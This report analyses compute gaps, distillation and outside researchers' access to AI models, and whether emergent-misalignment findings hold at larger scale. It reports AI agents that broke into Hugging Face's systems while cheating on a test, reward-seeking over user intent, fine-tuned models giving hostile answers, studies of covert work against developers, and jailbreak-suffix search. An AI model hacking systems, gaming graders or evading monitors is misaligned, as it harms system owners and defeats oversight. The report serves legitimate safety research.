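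Published estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a fixed result falls range from about 3 times to 60 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of the low estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year. Amodei's 2025 guess was 4 times, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3 times from a study of prices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, but the median of its trend lines is 16 times, and it forecasts about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

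The disagreement is partly about what to measure. MIRI's figures are for catching up to a level that some model has already reached, which a follower can do with distillation and methods that others have tested. Progress at the frontier is about how much further the largest training run can go, and a company there has nobody to copy. Later models have also had more training in reasoning and more chances to be trained on benchmark questions, which raises their scores for a given amount of pretraining.

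The data are also thin. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Comparing just two models can give an absurd result. About half a year after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with an estimated one eighty-sixth of the compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of several thousand a year. More likely, Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently or the speculative estimate of its compute is too high.

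The rate determines how long a compute disadvantage lasts. The table gives the time until a follower can match the leader's present model, assuming the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and both benefit equally from better methods.

| Yearly saving | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 6 months |
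| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Frontier compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the last column is the fairer comparison for a company whose compute keeps pace. Most measured lags are shorter than the 10 months implied by a threefold saving. Either catching up is faster than the low estimates suggest, or benchmarks overstate the followers' abilities. In all cases, the follower stays behind because the leader advances at the same speed.

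### Savings that appear only at large scale

The table assumes that a better method saves every developer the same share of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) challenges this. It found that the largest gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, and from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' training rule with Chinchilla's. Both changes save a much larger share of compute in large runs. Developers who kept increasing their compute with the frontier gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while small developers gained little more than they did from better chips.

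When compute grows tenfold, the Chinchilla rule calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters, compared with 5.4 times under the older rule. Two developers who start from the same small model and follow different rules will have models of fairly similar size after one tenfold increase. After three, the model built under the older rule is about five times too large for its budget. Correcting the rule therefore saves a frontier company far more compute than a university team, which saves very little.

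*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the question as a straight line:

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

Suppose k is 10, so ten times the compute adds 10 points. A method that raises b by 10 points lets every developer reach its old score with a tenth of the compute. A method that raises k from 10 to 11, but makes no difference at 10^20 FLOP, adds 2 points at 10^22 FLOP and 6 points at 10^26. The paper assumes in its main estimate that only b changes, but notes that a change in k would give larger gains to developers with more compute.

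Researchers have changed their minds fairly recently about whether algorithmic progress is biased towards large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) allowed for changes in how loss falls with scale and judged their effect negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias as conclusively shown. It infers that even a leap in algorithm quality would not bring arbitrarily large advances until developers had the compute to use the better algorithms.

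This weakens the hope that good ideas will let small teams compete at the frontier, but it matters less for companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. In the example with k, a follower at 10^25 FLOP gains 5 points while a leader at 10^26 gains 6, so the follower still gets most of the benefit.

### Distillation

A follower can also use the leader's model directly. Distillation from a closed model usually works like this:

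1. The follower collects prompts of the kind it wants its own model to handle, such as mathematics problems or requests to fix software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers, with the written reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It removes duplicates and bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains its own base model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning.
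5. It may then continue with reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on the text of a closed model. In the original method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it outputs. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text.

Distillation takes little compute or money. According to Epoch AI, around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on them for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Four billion tokens would cost about $14,000 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million.

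DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the distilled models' scores on the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
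| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is close to its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several powers of ten on MATH, so a company that cares about one narrow skill can save far more compute than one that wants a general model.

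Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for general ability severalfold, which would be too little to close a tenfold compute gap. The evidence for this is indirect. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models also provide some evidence, if they are much smaller than the models they learned from. In head-to-head comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

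In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI suggests MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what R1's distillation needed. Lambert thought so much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but the number of tokens is not a measure of how much they contributed to a model's ability.

The White House later claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, though some experts were sceptical, according to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it. He also points to the model's size of 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any open model at the time. The timing supports his view, since Kimi K3 appeared within seven weeks of Fable 5's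 public release, which is enough time to improve post-training but hardly enough to pretrain a model of that size.

Leading developers can limit distillation by hiding their models' reasoning. They can also restrict access to their best models, as Anthropic does with Mythos, so that followers have to distill from older or weaker ones.

Imitation also leaves gaps that a follower has to fill with its own reinforcement learning. If a student model learns from thousands of records in which the teacher repairs programs without a serious mistake, it may have no example of how to recover when it makes one partway through a repair. Reinforcement learning gives it practice with its own errors.

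### Training across the internet

Developers who cannot afford a large data centre could pool chips in many places. The main obstacle is communication, because the chips normally have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the gradients take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, while the computation for each step may take seconds.

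The usual remedy for slow connections between sites is to let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and exchange only the accumulated changes, in compressed form. If the sites communicate every 500 steps and compress the data a hundredfold, each exchange takes about 12 seconds over the same connection. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so if the sites communicate too rarely, the model learns less from the same amount of text. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because most of them only have to generate answers, and text takes little bandwidth to send.

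Covenant-72B was trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and its developers described it in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind. By the 6ND rule, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Pooled training can produce a useful model, but it was still far too small to create another frontier developer.

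### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long followers take to reach a given level, not how much more the leaders can do by then. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, although Kimi K2.6's lag behind the older models it had matched grew by only three days. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months with a score of 51, when Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

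If models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the frontier, with six as his median guess. He thought the lag was shorter than before, but that "the months are denser now". In cybersecurity, for example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, so a follower whose lag in months stayed the same would have fallen much further behind in ability.

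The British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards switched off. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

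The difference was smaller in a simulated attack on a company network, where Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest model did so six or seven times. A follower's model may therefore already have a skill that seems exclusive to the leaders, but perform it too unreliably to be of much use.

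Whether this exclusive range matters commercially depends on what customers need. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, had open weights in August 2026. But closed providers received 96% of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025. The periods differ, and many customers of closed models buy elsewhere, but buyers seem willing to pay heavily for a lead of a few months. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI thinks this effect is still modest but could widen the gap in the next few years, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

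### What would show the lag closing or growing

The most useful evidence would be a fixed set of unpublished tests that one evaluator runs on every important model for several years. CAISI's tests come closest, but its trend compares American with Chinese models, so CAISI would have to include American open-weight models such as Ergo. The evaluator should report the lag between releases as well as on release days, along with the gap in ability. If developers with less compute were really catching up, both would shrink. If the lag stayed at four months while the list of tasks that only closed models can do grew longer, the leaders would be getting further ahead.

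Closed developers could publish when they finished training each model and when they began using it internally. Makers of open-weight models could publish their training compute and how many of their training tokens came from stronger models. If their lag behind the leaders held steady while their compute fell relative to the leaders', they would be making up the difference with better methods or distillation.

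Restrictions on access to the strongest models may help separate those two causes. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI sold general access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users. If followers take much longer to match Mythos in the skills that Anthropic withheld than to match GPT-5.5, that would suggest they had relied on access to the leaders' models.

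## What each kind of access lets an outside researcher do

When a frontier company withholds its best model from rivals, it also withholds it from most outside alignment researchers. These researchers can still query commercial models, retrain ones they can download, or train small ones from scratch, and many informative studies of this kind cost less than $50,000. Whatever their budget, outsiders find it much harder to learn what frontier models do inside the companies that build them.

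### Six kinds of access

The simplest experiment is to send prompts through a developer's interface and read the answers. A failure found this way is solid evidence, but finding no failures proves much less. If 1,000 prompts produce no deceptive answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a product that handles ten million similar requests a day would give 30,000 deceptive answers. These estimates hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research on how difficult it is to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test.

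Professional evaluators sometimes get more access than customers do. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy but keeps the weights. Betley, Tan and colleagues used such a service in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training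 examples asked for insecure code for a class. The experiment showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but it did not show what had changed inside GPT-4o.

Downloadable weights let researchers examine and change a model's internal vectors. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They averaged the model's internal vectors separately over misaligned and normal answers, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction. Removing that direction from the vectors made misaligned answers much rarer, even in copies trained on different bad advice. But Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders cannot trace what in the original training made the effect possible.

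A fully open model allows that kind of tracing. If Olmo 3 produced arguments against being shut down, a researcher could test its checkpoints to find when this started, search the training data for stories about disobedient machines, and repeat part of the training without them. The Olmo team published a sample of 10 billion midtraining tokens for experiments that need little compute, and used the release to study reinforcement learning directly from the base model. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the base model of Qwen3 32B, so nobody outside the company can compare the model before and after post-training.

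Some questions require a new pretraining run. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about biological weapons would be safer to publish. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, some with that text and some without. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

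None of these methods lets an outside researcher study an unreleased model or an incident inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

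The table compares what such studies can settle and roughly what they cost. It assumes that chips cost $2 per GPU-hour and that pretraining costs as much per FLOP as it did for Olmo 3. The figure for open weights assumes four GPUs running continuously for 123 days. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports these as the median number of chips and the median project length, based on published papers and a survey of researchers.

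| Access | Can answer | Cannot answer | Typical cost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often does the model fail on these prompts? | Does it behave better because it recognises a test? | $100 for 10,000 short answers; $12,500 for 1,000 long tasks | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Does training on one task change behaviour on others? | What changed inside the model? | Under $100 a run | Betley and colleagues |
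| Downloadable weights | Which internal features produce a behaviour? | Which training data taught it? | Up to $24,000 | Soligo and colleagues |
| Fully open model | When in training did the behaviour appear? | Would a frontier model learn it too? | $800 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Own pretraining run | Does leaving out some text prevent an ability? | Would this work with a thousand times the compute? | $42,000 per model | O'Brien and colleagues |
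| Work inside a developer | Did a frontier model misbehave in internal use, and did monitors notice? | Anything the developer keeps closed | $500,000 for six people for four months | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident |

(The other assumptions are $25 per million tokens for short answers and for fine-tuning, the $12.50 per task that AISI calculated for Opus 4.5, and staff costs of $250,000 per person a year.)

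### Why auditors want more than queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, internal vectors and gradients, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

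White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor is looking for 20 tokens that, added to a forbidden request, make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change just one of the 20. An auditor with only an interface has to try them, but one with the weights can backpropagate to the prompt and estimate the effect of all 2 million changes in a single pass. A short fine-tuning run can also bring out dangerous knowledge that prompts may miss because the model refuses the request.

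Black-box results can also mislead. If a separate filter blocks the test prompts, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model itself is cautious. When a model fails, the auditor can learn little about the cause from its answers, and so cannot tell whether a repair has removed the problem or only hidden it. An auditor who learns from training documents that the developer rewarded a coding model for passing tests will know to look for tampering with tests.

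Internal material can reveal flaws in a developer's risk assessment that an outside researcher could not find by prompting its model. In May 2026, for example, METR used non-public information to review Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates its own research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, which was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and level of detail.

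Casper and colleagues make a strong argument that white-box access allows more scrutiny than queries do. Their argument doesn't require white-box access to guarantee an answer, and it doesn't guarantee one, since nobody can yet read a model's aims from its weights. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because a report of no problems means little without that information.

### Why developers refuse

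Developers worry about security, misuse and trade secrets. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers also fear evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Proposed remedies included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

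Casper and colleagues think developers can give auditors deep access without letting them take anything away. Auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on site under legal duties of confidentiality. Evaluators already use some of these safeguards. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and most of its own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. Secrecy can protect evaluators too, since a company that knows the test questions could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. It also reports that in January 2026 the audit institute AVERI, with 47 co-authors, reached much the same conclusion as Casper and colleagues.

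These safeguards protect well against leaks but do not determine what an evaluator may publish. For example, the exact reward for a coding task could be both a valuable secret and the reason a model cheats. Reuters' sources describe arguments over such information and redactions of it.

### Who does research outside industry

Most published research on large models still comes from universities. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and used keywords to find those on foundation models (large pretrained models, including LLMs). They used GPT-4o mini to extract details such as funding and chips, and also surveyed 229 first authors. Counting some rejected papers, 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from industry. Only 13% of the papers focused on pretraining, and those used significantly more chips than the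 rest.

Academics can publish many papers and still be short of compute. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, and among the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could compare with the survey, 46% of authors had used more than they reported. Papers that used more compute tended to be cited more, although a famous institution may attract both compute and citations. Paper counts also leave out the experiments that researchers never started because they lacked chips.

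Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues looked for that effect in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), a data-driven survey of who carries out compute-intensive research. They found that purely academic teams had become rarer in such work, especially on foundation models. According to the summary in *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), this pushed public research towards evaluating and building on models that industry releases. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that influential models would get less independent scrutiny as a result.

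The divide is much clearer in counts of models than in counts of papers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough to study a downloadable model of moderate size, so academics can do a lot of alignment research, but mostly on models whose training they did not control.

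Scientists in other fields depend on industry's models too, and usually on small ones. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced 1,629 foundation models through 522,248 papers. In 2024 the average model developers built was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists adopted. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists adopted had open weights. They retrained or otherwise customised open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%, which fits the idea that weights permit a different kind of research. But use of closed models was growing much faster, from a low base.

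How researchers get their computing may influence which kind of model they choose. Trišović and Sivaloganathan used language models to extract the funding of 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 and to classify whether each paper only mentioned a foundation model, used one unchanged, or extended one. Papers supported by industry cloud credits used open-weight models less often than comparable papers. Papers supported by donated hardware or public supercomputer time used open-weight models more often, and also extended models more often. These are only correlations. A team that already wants a closed model has good reason to apply for credits, and 44% of the papers had no funding statement. Still, a funder that wants alignment researchers to look inside models should probably give them hardware instead of cloud credits.

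### What governments and companies offer

The pilot of the main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is working out how a permanent resource will run. NAIRR still has no permanent legal basis. Smaller universities may gain little from it, since researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on earlier national systems.

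National supercomputers can support much larger projects. The Swiss AI Initiative used one to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens. At Olmo 3's cost per FLOP, that training would have cost around $12 million. In Britain, a £1 million grant from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project could pay for the compute to train about thirty models like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

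Developers' credits are usually much smaller. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000. At AISI's price for Opus 4.5, that would cover 80 attempts at a long task, which is enough for a pilot study but hardly enough to measure rare behaviour carefully.

Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 comes to at least $33 million a day. The NAIRR award and the whole £27 million Alignment Project would each cover about one day of that spending. The same $35 million could also pay for more than 800 pretraining runs of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used. Public money on this scale cannot create a frontier developer, but it can pay for many controlled experiments. The value of those experiments depends on how well small models represent large ones.

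In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) accept that universities cannot compete at the frontier and want them to concentrate on judging and checking knowledge instead. Universities still need the developers' cooperation to do this for closed models.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access, but the negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

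Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share it when a question depends on it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted text.

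Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture has a conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

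OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots, and their scope is narrower. The table combines their terms with Anthropic's. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
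|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; publishes without a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
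| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These projects can answer questions that outsiders previously could not study. METR, for example, will be able to sample checkpoints from a frontier reinforcement learning run and search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for, a change that a researcher could not have observed from the finished model alone.

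But OpenAI's terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

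OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access for early 2027. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects currently checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover company practices, so it comes much closer to what both chief executives promised.

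## Whether alignment findings from small and open models hold at the frontier

Most alignment researchers outside frontier labs experiment on small or open models, so the value of their work depends on how closely those models resemble frontier ones.

Suppose a university team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, and the model then gives hostile answers to 10% of unrelated questions. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data stops the hostile answers. This finding could hold at the frontier in three ways. A frontier model might show the same behaviour after the same training, the same remedy might work on it, or the team might be able to predict the size of the effect, say 30%, from measurements on several smaller models. The behaviour can carry over without the remedy, and the remedy can carry over without anyone knowing in advance how well it will work.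 Prediction would help developers most, because they have to choose a method before they pay for a large training run.

### Emergent misalignment in models of different sizes

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general, is the best test case so far because researchers have looked for it in both closed and open models. Betley and colleagues found the first example in GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same result, and finds the same effect with wrong advice in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each of these fields caused more misalignment than insecure code did.

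In the widest comparison, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the loss of alignment from insecure code, relative to secure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

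| Open model | Parameters | Loss in each run | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | Both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 and 2.29 | One run |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 and 2.06 | One run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 and 1.00 | One run |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | – | Neither run |

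A team that had tried this only on an 8-billion-parameter model would have missed a failure that is easy to produce in GPT-4o. Larger models were generally more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67), but size explains less than half of the variation. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the chat model lost about twice as much alignment on average as the base model. Post-training probably matters too, although there were only two runs per model.

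The training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90. Some of this misalignment may not have spread to new subjects, because questions about harming people are close to the medical advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical, financial and sports advice. Even the smallest possible LoRA correction to the weights was enough to produce it.

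Models of similar size can still react differently to the same data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on those three kinds of bad advice, and only Qwen trained on financial advice became clearly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, which the researchers think suppressed the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27–35% for the same three subjects. The results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a failed replication in a small model may be due to the training mix as well as the model's size.

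The measured rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% for GPT-4o on eight questions they had selected for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Rates for a small model and a frontier model are therefore comparable only if both models were asked the same questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters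 of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Training less therefore carried over from open models to a closed one, GPT-4o, though that model is far behind the frontier of 2026. It worked less well in open models trained on medical advice, where misalignment appeared so early that stopping in time always meant giving up more than 10% of task performance.

Researchers may be able to forecast some of this from a model's internals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal vectors on the test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. But this method needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed frontier model.

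### Teaching values during pretraining

Fine-tuning studies start with a model that someone else has pretrained. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had to train their own models for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* because they changed pretraining itself. They gave another model a constitution, a written list of values, and used it to write first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents. After a passage about a fraud, for example, a comment might explain why deceiving people is wrong. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

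The team compared models trained on these comments throughout pretraining, only at the end, or not at all. It then fine-tuned every model on the same 300,000 conversations. One test used moral dilemmas in which some choices were dangerous, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial to keep the drug available. In another, the models had to identify which of four actions complied with the constitution.

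| Result of adding comments throughout pretraining | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risky choices, compared with no comments | About 2 points | About 18 points |
| Reduction in risky choices, compared with comments only at the end | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Gain on hard constitution questions, compared with comments only at the end | About 7 points | About 14 points |
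| Cost of one pretraining run | 790 GPU-hours | 6,300 GPU-hours |

A university could afford all of this work. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost about $1,600 for the smaller model and $12,600 for the larger one. Writing the comments for the larger model took another 13,000 GPU-hours (about $26,000), roughly twice as much as training it.

The smaller model showed little of the improvement on moral dilemmas, so a team that tested only that model would have underestimated the method. The larger run used about nine times as much compute, with both more parameters and more text, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Two runs are also too few to establish a trend. The estimated compute for Grok 4 is about 55,000 times that of the larger run. If each ninefold increase in compute added another 16 points, the reduction in risky choices at Grok 4's scale would be about 98 points out of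 a possible 100. The gains almost certainly flatten long before that, but nobody has measured where.

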